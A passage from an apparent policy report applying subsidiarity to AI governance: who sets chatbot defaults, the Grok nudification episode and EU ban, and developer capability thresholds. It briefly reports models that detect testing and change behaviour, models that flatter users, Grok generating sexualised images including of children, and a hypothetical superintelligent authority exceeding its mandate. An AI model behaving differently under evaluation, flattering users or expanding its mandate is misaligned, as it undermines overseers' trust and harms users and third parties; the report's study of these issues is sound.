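The first question identifies whose interests count. Economists prefer decisions to be made by the smallest unit that bears both the costs and the benefits. *Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* applies this principle to territories, but it has to be adapted for AI because the relevant group is often not a territory. The group may be all the patients of one hospital, or everyone whom a misused model could harm.

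A decision should move up only if the answer to the second question is no and the answer to the third is yes. Voluntary cooperation counts towards a yes to the second question, as it does in German constitutional law, but only if it is credible. Ederveen and colleagues consider cooperation unreliable when the parties cannot check one another, have strong reasons to cheat and do not expect sanctions. Hospitals could probably share lists of bad chatbot answers without any central power, because each gains from the others' lists. Rival developers would find it much harder to keep a promise to one another to delay a profitable product.

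The fourth question limits the transfer, and the fifth sets a condition on it. If nobody affected can challenge the higher level's decision, the decision needs a route of appeal or an expiry date before it moves. Decisions can also move back down. Pelkmans (2006), in *Testing for Subsidiarity*, criticises the habit of treating subsidiarity only as a way to return powers to member states, and a test that only sent powers upwards would be just as one-sided. A hospital that cannot test a chatbot today may be able to in two years, when the tools are cheaper.

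Suppose a developer releases a new version of the model behind the Porto hospital's chatbot, and someone has to decide when the hospital will switch to it. The switch mostly affects the hospital's patients, and with enough notice the hospital can test the new version on questions that patients have asked before. It should therefore choose the date for ordinary changes. But the hospital may be unable to detect a security flaw in the old version that lets attackers read medical records, while the developer can. The developer also bears the cost of running old versions. It should therefore take over only the power to force an urgent security update and to set a final date for retiring the old version. The hospital should be able to dispute what counts as urgent, and to return to the old version if the new one performs badly and the flaw doesn't make returning unsafe. Leaving the date entirely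 to the developer would be simpler, but it would take away a choice that the hospital can make well.

### The cost of one rule for everyone

The economist Wallace Oates studied the same choice between levels in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His "decentralization theorem" compares a uniform policy with one that each community chooses for itself. As *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025) explains, local choices are better if communities want different things and there are no spillovers or savings from acting on a large scale. If there are spillovers, the losses they cause have to be weighed against the losses from making everyone follow the same rule.

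In an invented example, three groups of equal size use the same chatbot and want its strictness set at 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the rule and the strictness that person wants. A uniform rule of 5 gives people in the three groups losses of 9, 0 and 9, an average of 6. This is the lowest average loss possible under a uniform rule. A rule of 6, for instance, gives losses of 16, 1 and 4, an average of 7.

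If each group sets its own rule, this average loss of 6 disappears, but each person suffers a spillover *s* from the other groups' choices. The uniform rule removes a share *r* of that spillover. The average loss is *s* under local rules and 6 + (1 − *r*)*s* under the uniform rule, so the uniform rule is better only when *r* times *s* exceeds 6.

| Spillover per person (*s*) | Loss with local rules | Loss with a uniform rule that removes all the spillover (*r* = 1) | Loss with a uniform rule that removes half of it (*r* = 0.5) |
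|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 16 | 16 | 6 | 14 |

The uniform rule is worth having only if the spillover exceeds 6 when *r* = 1, or 12 when *r* = 0.5. A serious spillover is therefore not enough to justify a central rule, because the rule also has to work. A spillover of 8 would justify the rule at *r* = 1 but not at *r* = 0.5.

The threshold of 6 is the variance of what the three groups want, so it is lower when they agree more. If they wanted 4, 5 and 6 instead, a uniform rule of 5 would cause an average loss of only two thirds of a point, and a very small spillover could justify it.

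A common minimum may be better than either purely local rules or a uniform rule. Suppose the higher level requires a strictness of at least 4 and lets each group go further. Only the group that wanted 2 loses anything, and its loss of 4 averages about 1.3 per person across all the groups. If the spillover is 8 and this minimum removes half of it, the total loss is about 5.3, compared with 8 under local rules and 6 under a uniform rule that removes the whole spillover. *Tobin Meets Oates* reports a similar result from a model of public services, in which a common minimum with local additions is more efficient than the other systems analysed, for a range of assumptions about how much people care that others have enough. This is why the fourth question asks for the least that the higher level must take over.

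Oates assumed that central policy is uniform. Ederveen and colleagues argue that it often is, because a central government struggles to learn what each place wants and faces political trouble if it treats one place more generously than another. The first reason is weaker for software, because a developer can let each hospital choose its own settings and doesn't need to know the choices in advance. A developer therefore has less excuse than a government for imposing one rule.

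The gains from local choice also depend on people with similar wishes living in the same place, which *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* lists as one of Oates's conditions. Suppose the three groups in the example were spread evenly across Portugal, Poland and Finland. Each country would then choose 5, and the average loss from disagreement would still be 6 everywhere, so giving the decision to national governments would achieve nothing. Letting each user choose would remove the loss without anyone having to move. For some AI decisions, then, the relevant lower level is the individual rather than the country.

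The spillovers in the example are harmful, but spillovers can also be beneficial. If one hospital tests a chatbot thoroughly and publishes the results, other hospitals gain too. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* shows that greater beneficial spillovers can weaken the case for central control. This happens when communities left to themselves would spend more on the shared good than the centre would, so each benefits more from its neighbours' spending.

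The formula omits rights. If the group that wants a strictness of 2 wants it so that it can harass the others, the formula still counts a stricter rule as a loss of 9 for that group. A patient's right not to face discrimination should not depend on what a group wants on average.

Oates also left out the abuse of central power, because he assumed that every government serves its public. Ederveen and colleagues drop this assumption and find reasons to be suspicious of every level. People who favour European integration may be more likely to apply for jobs at the Commission, and may then seek more power for it. Lobbyists may find one central policymaker cheaper to influence than many local ones, although economic theory does not settle which level is easier to capture. A developer has an even more obvious interest in its own rules.

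Finally, the formula treats irreversible harm like any other loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 points counts the same as a certain loss of 1 point. A community can recover from many small losses, but perhaps not from the large one. Local choice lets places experiment and learn from one another's mistakes, but that advantage disappears if the first mistake is permanent.

### When the company holds the information

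A principle that gives decisions to the lowest competent level may give them to whoever has the information, which with AI is usually the developer. If only OpenAI can tell whether an update has made dosing advice less reliable, the hospital seems to fail the second question, and a regulator may fail it too.

An expert can advise without making the final decision, or can decide under rules that others set. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how American administrative law handles agencies that know more than the legislature and courts overseeing them. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially clear when it delegates a very important question. The agency has to announce a proposed rule and let people comment on it. Judges who cannot tell whether the agency reached the best answer can still check whether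 it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons.

Caputo wants to apply these lessons to AI systems that take part in governance, but a government could also apply them to developers. A developer might have to announce a change in advance, explain it and answer objections from hospitals. However, unlike an agency, which Congress creates and whose mandate it can narrow, a company exists without a mandate from a legislature, so its duty to give reasons has to come from a law or a contract.

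Disclosure may not be enough either. Rost reports that some recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so an outsider with full access to a developer's records might still misjudge the model. The developer faces the same problem, and if it cannot fully trust its own tests, its claim to be the competent level is weaker too.

### When the lower level never gets the chance to learn

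Competence also depends on earlier decisions about who gets the tools, money and staff. A developer that gives hospitals no records of their chatbot's answers can later say that hospitals can't monitor the chatbot. A government can leave an authority without staff and then transfer its work on the grounds that it has achieved little. In his assessment of the AI Act, Rost notes that 14 of the 27 member states had named no national authority by the deadline, and argues that subsidiarity works poorly when lower bodies lack the resources to use their powers.

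This is why the second question includes what the lower level could do if it had help. According to E-International Relations, the support that higher levels should give under subsidiarity includes helping smaller units develop their own capacity to decide. If the hospital could monitor its chatbot once it had the records, the developer should supply them before it takes over the monitoring.

Helping the lower level do the work itself can cost too much, though. A rural clinic with two doctors will not become good at testing language models at any reasonable cost, and it would be wasteful for every clinic to try. Moving the work to a higher level may be right in such cases, but an expiry date would require the higher level to show again that it is needed. The AI Office's new powers have no such date, so national authorities may have little reason to build the expertise they would need to take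 the work back.

### An authority that is better at everything

Rost raises a more basic objection in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). Rost imagines a superintelligent AI system with authority over a limited set of problems, such as checking whether countries comply with treaties. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can suspend the system and must renew its mandate regularly. Rost also assumes that the system sincerely tries to do its job.

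Subsidiarity would normally limit such an authority to problems that lower levels have shown they cannot handle. But Rost argues that if the system is better than any human institution at nearly every task, it meets this condition for an ever wider range of problems. Its remit could then grow in three ways. Legislatures might give it more work because it did the first task well. It might exceed its mandate in a crisis and receive approval afterwards because it succeeded. Or it might find links between its own field and neighbouring ones, and claim that it has to coordinate them. Even if every step in the first case were democratic, people would still end up governing very little themselves.

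The objection is strongest against a test based only on who would do better. Under the EU's separate sufficiency condition, a hospital whose chatbot rarely makes a serious mistake would keep its power, however well a superintelligent system might perform. This blocks much of the expansion that Rost fears, but possibly not for long, because people's idea of "well enough" tends to change once they see something better. A hospital that accepts one serious mistake in 10,000 conversations may find that rate hard to defend to a patient's family when another system makes one in a million.

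Rost's own answer relies on the value of self-government, which superior skill does not refute. Rost adds that the limits still need enforcement. A constitution could make the mandate hard to expand, lawmakers could write rules for emergencies in advance, and an independent body could settle disputes about boundaries. Rost considers these difficult but familiar problems of institutional design. The larger worry, which subsidiarity does not resolve, is whether people could enforce any limit against a system that understood them much better than they understood it.

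A milder version of the same drift can happen without superintelligence. A hospital might let a developer choose its chatbot's instructions, then its tests and then its complaints procedure, because each time the developer does the job better and more cheaply. Each step could pass the first four questions. The fifth matters more as the steps add up, because a hospital with no staff who understand the system can no longer contest what the developer does with it.

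### Several authorities instead of one

People usually apply subsidiarity to find the one level that should decide. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied "polycentric" systems, which have many centres of decision that are formally independent.

In the 1970s, American reformers wanted to merge small police departments into large ones to save money. Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments in Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis and other cities, and found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. They also found that two departments rarely duplicated each other's work for the same residents. Patrols benefited from being local, but metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few producers supplied radio communications and crime laboratories, which benefited from scale.

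AI supervision could follow the same pattern, with hospitals monitoring their own chatbots and sharing a central laboratory for difficult tests. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes a broader division, in which developers test and document their models, deployers monitor them locally, regulators set standards and enforce them, and civil society criticises all of them. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies Ostrom's principles for lasting institutions within companies, using them to design rules that keep employees and AI agents working towards the organisation's goals.

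If one authority fails or a company captures it, another with overlapping powers can still act. Shared enforcement under the Digital Services Act provides this backup when an authority fails. But overlap duplicates some work, and each authority may wait for another to act. Ostrom's evidence also concerns public bodies with their own staff and equipment, whereas hospitals may share an AI model. If a thousand hospitals run on the same model, one fault can affect them all at once. Independent decisions about AI therefore require some variety in models, which no single hospital can provide.

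### Setting values locally

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) apply polycentric ideas to the values that AI systems express. Several of them work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, although they write in a personal capacity. They argue that some central direction is probably workable for preventing harm but not for helping people to live well, which depends on local knowledge and on personal trade-offs that no central body can make for everyone. In their view, any central definition of the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism.

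They object that "a handful of scientists" largely decide the character and values of the leading models, and that governments often lack the technical agility to correct this. They would let communities write their own sets of values and add them to a shared model. A parent might buy a set of values for home schooling from an educational charity, and an online forum might choose how strict its assistant should be. Members who disagreed with their group's values could copy and change them, and leave.

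In terms of the worked example, the argument is that people's wishes about the good life vary widely and have small spillovers, so a uniform rule would suit many people badly and achieve little. This is convincing for an assistant's tone, its religious outlook or how hard it pushes someone to exercise, but less so where safety and the good life overlap. A chatbot's conversation with a depressed teenager about whether life is worth living involves both, so somebody has to decide which rule applies.

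The proposal would also suit developers in one respect, since Laukkonen and colleagues want to shift the burden of alignment from them to a market of outside providers. If a community's package led to harm, the developer and the package's author could each blame the other's work.

Local control can also fail the people it is meant to serve. Althusius's rule that wives obey their husbands already carried this danger. The freedom to leave protects adults who know they have alternatives. In the home-schooling case, the parent chooses the package and the child lives with the effects, often without knowing that other versions exist. The child needs a minimum that no package can remove, set by someone other than the parent or the package's author.

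## Who sets what an AI system will say or refuse by default

A patient at the Porto hospital takes a nitrate for chest pain. He asks the hospital's chatbot whether he can also take sildenafil (Viagra), and how soon after his heart attack he can have sex. Taking both drugs can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure, so a vague or prudish answer could harm him. The chatbot's answer depends on five layers of rules, each limited by the ones before it: the law, the developer's hard limits, the developer's defaults, the deployer's changes and the patient's own settings.

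### Who may override whom

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, both publish documents that describe how these layers should work. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions at five levels (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come first, and no message can override them. Most are prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks or to direct physical harm. System rules come second, and OpenAI can vary them between products or according to a user's age. The instructions of the "developer" come third. OpenAI uses that word for the customer who builds on its model, such as the Porto hospital. The user's instructions come fourth, and guidelines come last. Context alone can override a guideline. For example, a request for a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

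OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the rules for a model's behavior into hard rules, which include root and system rules, and defaults. Some defaults, such as tone, can vary with context, while truthfulness and objectivity change only when someone explicitly asks. OpenAI wants those changes to be visible so that the model's account of the facts doesn't drift unnoticed.

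OpenAI's reasons for this order resemble subsidiarity. The company writes that it imposes root rules only where it believes the broad range of customers and users needs them. To avoid paternalism, it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level. But it decides for itself when a root rule is necessary, much as the Commission reviews its own proposals after a yellow card. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. Outsiders can send comments but have no vote on the text.

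OpenAI has slightly limited its own discretion. Until September 2025, the top level of the Spec ranked equally with OpenAI's system messages, the instructions it adds to a particular product. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company then renamed the top level "root" and ranked it above system messages, so a system message can no longer lift a root rule. OpenAI can still rewrite root rules, and it revised the Spec twice more in 2025 and twice in 2026.

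The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. The order of authority is unchanged. OpenAI sets the boundaries, its customers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI also deleted most of its detailed style rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that style should now follow users' preferences more closely, which moves decisions about style down to them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main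 complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, relies less on ranked rules and more on Claude's judgement. Claude should treat a deployer's instructions roughly like those of a reasonably trusted employer, and give users somewhat less latitude. Deployers can widen or narrow Claude's defaults and decide how much users may change them. No one can override a few hard constraints, including a ban on sexual material involving children. The constitution also protects users against deployers. Whatever a deployer's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

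Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) was the first systematic audit of models against their developers' own published rules. It used one model to write test prompts for each rule and measured whether other models' answers complied. Across 16 models from six developers, it found compliance gaps of up to 20%. A hospital therefore has to test a model's defaults as well as read the developer's description of them.

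### The patient's question at each layer

The law allows a chatbot to explain the danger of mixing nitrates and sildenafil, although rules on medical devices and patient data may affect how the hospital can offer the service. OpenAI's hard rules also allow it, because the question involves no child and no threat to anyone else. By default, the model should answer truthfully, warn the patient plainly, and tell him to ask his cardiologist when sex will be safe.

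The hospital can improve on this or make it worse. Since 24 November 2026 it has been able to choose a healthcare configuration of OpenAI's models, which can search an index of medical evidence and cite what it finds, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. But a cautious manager might instruct the chatbot to avoid the subject of sex altogether, and under OpenAI's Spec the model should generally obey. OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but only encourages its customers to offer the same. Under Anthropic's approach, the chatbot should at least tell the patient that it can't discuss the matter, and warn him if he seems about to take the pill.

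The patient's own settings come last. He can ask for blunter language or a shorter answer, but he can't restore a subject that the hospital has removed. At home he can ask ChatGPT the same question, and OpenAI's defaults will apply without the hospital's restrictions.

Small changes to the request can change who decides the answer. If the user appears to be 15, OpenAI's under-18 principles, added in December 2025, rule out sexualised role-play but not factual guidance. If an adult asks the hospital's chatbot for an erotic story, it will probably refuse, because the hospital has no reason to allow it. On a fiction site, the answer would depend more on OpenAI. Its February 2025 Spec banned sexual content involving minors and allowed erotica only in some contexts, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI was planning a "grown-up mode"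 for some adult content. If the patient asks for a realistic nude picture of his nurse, neither the hospital nor OpenAI can choose to allow it, because EU law now bans AI systems that make such pictures without her consent.

### How far people disagree, and how far a default steers them

Who chooses a model's default answers matters more when people want different answers. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, with the answers of 21 leading models. People's preferences varied significantly more than the models' answers did. The similarity between models also undermines the usual way of learning what people want, which is to ask them to choose between several answers. If those answers all express much the same outlook, people's choices can't reveal a wish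 for a different one.

Under the formula derived from Oates, such wide disagreement means that a uniform default substantially reduces welfare, even if a national government sets it for just one country.

A default can change users' opinions, so the fact that most people keep it doesn't show that it suits them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from a model that the researchers had set to favour one side. The suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The experiment covered one topic in one sitting, so it does not show how long the effect lasts. But the participants had not asked for an opinionated assistant, and a developer that accidentally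 sets a similar default could influence millions of people.

### What a developer's training takes away from deployers

A deployer's right to change a default matters little if the model doesn't respond to the change. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) investigated how far training narrows the recommendations an organisation can get. He wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a commercial one. In one, a food factory finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and can either halt production or continue and monitor. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times in a neutral wording and 50 times in each of three wordings that added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors.

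Park tested small commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta's small open model Llama before and after its final training. He counted a reversal when a model chose the cautious option at least half the time under the neutral wording but less than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before final training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
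| Llama after final training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

He explains the pattern with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a model chooses the cautious option with probability *p*, moving it to an even split requires a shift of at least −½ ln[4*p*(1 − *p*)]. This threshold is about 0.5 when *p* is 0.9, 1.6 when it is 0.99 and 2.8 when it is 0.999, so a default becomes much harder to undo as *p* approaches 1. The trained version of Llama behaved roughly as predicted. Pressure reversed its choice in two of the four dilemmas with the lowest thresholds and in none of the nine with the highest.

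A second experiment asked the two versions of Llama to rank five groups with a stake in a company's decision. Before the final training, shareholders came first in 69% of rankings and customers in 8%. Afterwards, shareholders came first in 28% and customers in 42%. Training changed which group the model favoured but hardly changed the overall imbalance between the groups.

Chance may explain some of the "reversals" in the first experiment. Before its final training, Llama chose the cautious option about 49% of the time, which is close to guessing. A model that chose at random 50 times would pick caution fewer than 25 times in about 44% of such runs, so it would produce many reversals without reacting to the pressure. Park also deliberately kept his prompts simple. They describe pressure but don't include the explicit instructions a deployer would use to override a default, so they may understate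 how much a hospital or factory could change the model's behavior.

The difference between the two commercial models is harder to dismiss, because both received the same prompts. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, pressure reversed GPT's recommendation in 78% of cases and Claude's in 11%. Neither model reversed its recommendation in any dilemma about honesty or physical safety. Park concludes that an organisation partly chooses its values when it chooses a developer, and he advises testing a model before buying it and again after every update.

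Whether such rigidity is a loss depends on who bears the effects. The people who would eat the contaminated food have no say in what the factory does. If the model keeps recommending that production stop, the factory's managers lose some discretion, but customers are probably safer.

### Four claims to the decision

Users have the best claim to decide on answers that mainly affect themselves. The heart patient knows whether he prefers blunt or gentle answers, and nobody else suffers if he chooses badly. Respecting a user's choice can mean refusing him something later. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance a person has consented to from goals imposed by someone else, so a man who is trying to stop gambling could ask his chatbot to withhold betting tips even if he later begs for them.

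But people tend to like being told that they are right, so a chatbot that gives each user what they like could just reinforce that user's views. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers about a personal conflict left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet participants rated those answers more highly. The other person in the conflict is also harmed, so whether a chatbot flatters its user is not a purely private choice. OpenAI's rule for objectivity is a reasonable compromise, because it makes the model candid by default but lets users ask for uncritical support.

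In professional settings, the deployer often knows better than the user or the developer what a chatbot should say. A poisons unit needs frank information about lethal doses that a homework assistant has no reason to volunteer. A court can also hold a hospital responsible for what its chatbot tells patients. But a deployer's interests can differ from its users'. OpenAI gives its customers broad latitude because it expects those who impose "overly restrictive rules" on users to be less competitive. Competition may work that way for shopping assistants, but a patient can't easily change hospitals because a chatbot withholds information. If a religious hospital tells its chatbot not to discuss contraception, the patient may not even realise that something is missing. Anthropic's solution seems better because it lets the hospital restrict the subject but requires the chatbot to tell patients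 there is something it can't discuss.

The developer can see patterns of misuse that no single deployer sees, and the refusals it trains into a model also protect people from careless deployers. Training has made such refusals much more reliable. Laukkonen and colleagues report that early language models rejected almost no harmful requests, while current ones reject more than 97%. The case for letting the developer set the default is strong for refusals to help with weapons or hacking, which are safeguards for dangerous capabilities.

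The case for letting developers set the defaults is weaker for sex, religion or politics, because a few companies would set one standard for countries that disagree. A Californian company's standard of decency may seem too strict to a Dutch teacher and too permissive to an Indonesian parent. OpenAI's practice of reserving root rules for what nearly everyone needs would limit the damage if the company followed it strictly, but no outside body checks whether it does.

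National law can answer some of this. Portuguese voters can remove the politicians who set an age limit for erotic chatbots, and the limit binds even developers that would prefer none. Enforcement is the weak point. When Britain began to require age checks for online pornography in July 2025, Proton, which sells VPN software that disguises a user's location, reported that British sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%. Stricter checks would stop more teenagers, but adults would also have to do more to prove their age. The heart patient might never ask ChatGPT his question if he had to upload his identity card first.

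Governments can also use speech laws to suppress criticism of themselves, a danger that age limits mostly lack. OpenAI promises to tell users of its own products when local laws significantly change a model's behaviour. This helps people notice censorship but doesn't prevent it. Courts that can strike down a speech law are a better safeguard, but not every country has them.

### Grok and the nudification ban

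In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from X's sister company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Some users asked for bikinis or transparent clothing, and some of the people in the photographs were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

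The company could have stopped this faster than anyone else, because it controlled the model, the chatbot and the platform. The people in the photographs could report a post, and the police could pursue the user who had requested it, but neither could prevent more posts like it.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers | Reported the images to prosecutors |
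| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X | Limited Grok's image tool on the platform to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X | Announced that Grok would stop editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes |
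| 26 January | European Commission | Opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act |
| March | Council and European Parliament | Each added a ban to its position on the Digital Omnibus |
| 8 July | Council and European Parliament | Adopted the final regulation, which the EU published on 24 July |

National authorities were among the first to react. X's first measure left the tool available to anyone who paid. It announced a stronger one only after two countries had blocked Grok and others had started investigations. National pressure probably helped, although no regulator had yet ruled against the company. But national remedies can be blunt. Indonesia's block removed access to the whole chatbot and did nothing for Indonesians whose photographs people abroad had uploaded.

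The matter moved to EU level for both legal and practical reasons. X is a very large platform, so the Commission enforces its duties on systemic risk under the Digital Services Act. But that Act regulates online services such as platforms, and a nudification app can work without one. The AI Act could apply to the app, but none of its original bans covered this use. A member state could have passed its own ban, but a picture made in Vilnius can humiliate a person in Porto, and the developer may be in neither country.

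The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not contain the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces it to the Council, which put the ban in its March negotiating mandate while the Parliament adopted a similar one. National parliaments therefore received a text for subsidiarity review that lacked one of the final law's most important rules, just as the AI Act proposal had lacked the rules on general-purpose models. They would probably have found little to object to in the ban.

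The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without free and informed consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the rules if its system is meant to produce such material. It also breaks them, even if it calls its product a general image editor, when the system's design makes such results reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and it has not taken adequate technical measures to prevent them. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for that purpose. The heavier duty therefore falls on the developer, which can remove the function for everyone.

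Some of what happened on X may still fall outside the ban. A degrading picture of a woman in a bikini does not necessarily show intimate parts. Someone who uses such a tool privately is not a deployer under the AI Act, so that use is left to national criminal law. A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish sexually explicit deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. The AI Office will supervise Grok on X, while national authorities will supervise independent apps that use someone else's model.

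The case for an EU rule is good when judged by the five questions. Most of the people harmed are not the users, and they can live anywhere. Neither they nor their governments could prevent the harm alone. xAI could have prevented it, but at first did not. An EU ban applies to every developer that sells in the single market, and it covers only a narrow part of the decision. Countries, companies and adult users can still disagree about nudity, erotica and satire.

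### Which defaults belong low

The same questions give different answers for different defaults, even within the single subject of sex.

| Default | Who should set it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, length and bluntness | User | The user bears the effects and can reverse the choice at once |
| Agreement or candour | Developer, with an explicit switch for the user | People like flattery, and others share the cost |
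| Subjects that a hospital's chatbot covers | Hospital, with a duty to tell patients what it leaves out | The hospital knows its patients, but they can't choose another chatbot |
| Warnings about immediate danger to life | Developer, as a hard limit | A deployer may leave them out by mistake, and the harm can be permanent |
| Erotica for adults | User, where the service offers it | Consenting adults cause little spillover |
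| Minimum age for erotica | National law | Countries differ, and children can't protect themselves by changing a setting |
| Sexual images of real people without consent | EU law, backed by the developer's hard limits | The victims are outsiders and may live in any country |

The warning about danger to life needs the most explanation, because it takes a choice away from hospitals that usually choose well. The developer only has to make sure that no instruction can stop the chatbot from warning a patient who writes that he has taken sildenafil with his nitrate and feels faint. A hospital would lose very little. It could still write its own medical advice and decide whether the warning sends the patient to its emergency department or to the national emergency number.

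Responsibility for defaults on political questions is harder to assign. A default that leans one way could shift the opinions of people who never asked for advice, and an election result affects everyone, including those who don't use chatbots. Leaving the choice to users risks creating echo chambers, and a deployer may be a newspaper or a party with a side to promote. The developer may have its own reasons to favour a politician, and a government has the worst conflict of interest. The least bad arrangement is probably for the developer to publish a neutral default that users can explicitly override, and for independent researchers in each country to test whether it is neutral there.

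Even this would not properly answer the fifth question, about who can contest a decision. Under the Digital Services Act, people can appeal when a platform removes their posts. A patient whose chatbot wrongly refuses to answer has no clearly comparable right, and he may never learn whether OpenAI or the hospital was responsible for the refusal. If the chatbot said which layer a refusal came from, he would at least know where to complain.

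## Who sets the limits on dangerous capabilities

The Porto hospital can test what its chatbot says about sildenafil, but not whether the underlying model would help someone make a pathogen. Others therefore have to choose a capability threshold, measure the model's capabilities, judge whether it has crossed the threshold, and decide what follows. Developers currently make most of these decisions, and governments intervene at a few points.

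### Four decisions about one model

Developers usually describe a threshold in words before they have a model that might reach it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To measure this ability, a developer can ask novices to simulate the main steps in a biological attack, let only some of them use the model, and compare the two groups' success rates.

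Suppose that in a trial, 20 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 8 of 100 succeed without it. The difference is 12 percentage points, but with groups this small the true effect could plausibly be from about 3 to 21 points. If the threshold is 10 points, we can't tell from the trial whether the model has crossed it. A regulator who had to prove the model dangerous would fail, and so would a developer who had to prove it safe. The judgement then depends on who carries the burden of proof, as it often does when someone proposes to move a power from Portugal to the EU.

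Even after a clear result, the developer would still have to decide whether to add filters that block questions about pathogens, offer the model only to vetted laboratories, delay the release or abandon it. Filters might inconvenience a few vaccine researchers, while abandoning the model would deny it to every hospital that wanted it for something harmless.

### What developers decide for themselves

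Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in 2023, as "a voluntary framework". It sets out the dangerous capabilities the company looks for and how the company will respond to them. Anthropic revises the policy often, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. The revisions may well have improved the thresholds, since early attempts to define such dangers were bound to need correction, but Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to make them.

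The threshold for AI research, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, shows how much room there is for judgement. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it believed the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, the company declared in a filing to American financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole. Declaring the threshold met was a cautious decision that Anthropic could have put off. The declaration was also unusual in having some outside check, because US securities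 law penalises misleading statements in a prospectus.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) gives the decision to the company's leadership, which takes advice from an internal safety group and answers to a board committee. Its "high" threshold covers models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and its "critical" threshold covers models that could open new ones. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses "critical capability levels" and requires an internal review when early-warning tests suggest that a model is approaching one. Rost's criticism that developers judge their own models applies to all three frameworks.

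Even well-intentioned developers have difficulty measuring dangerous capabilities. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how developers once used difficult tests to show that their models fell short of dangerous thresholds. When models began to pass nearly all the tasks, the tests could no longer show this. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* agrees with Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.6 under its third level of safeguards, but argues that the process behind the decision is "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next model.

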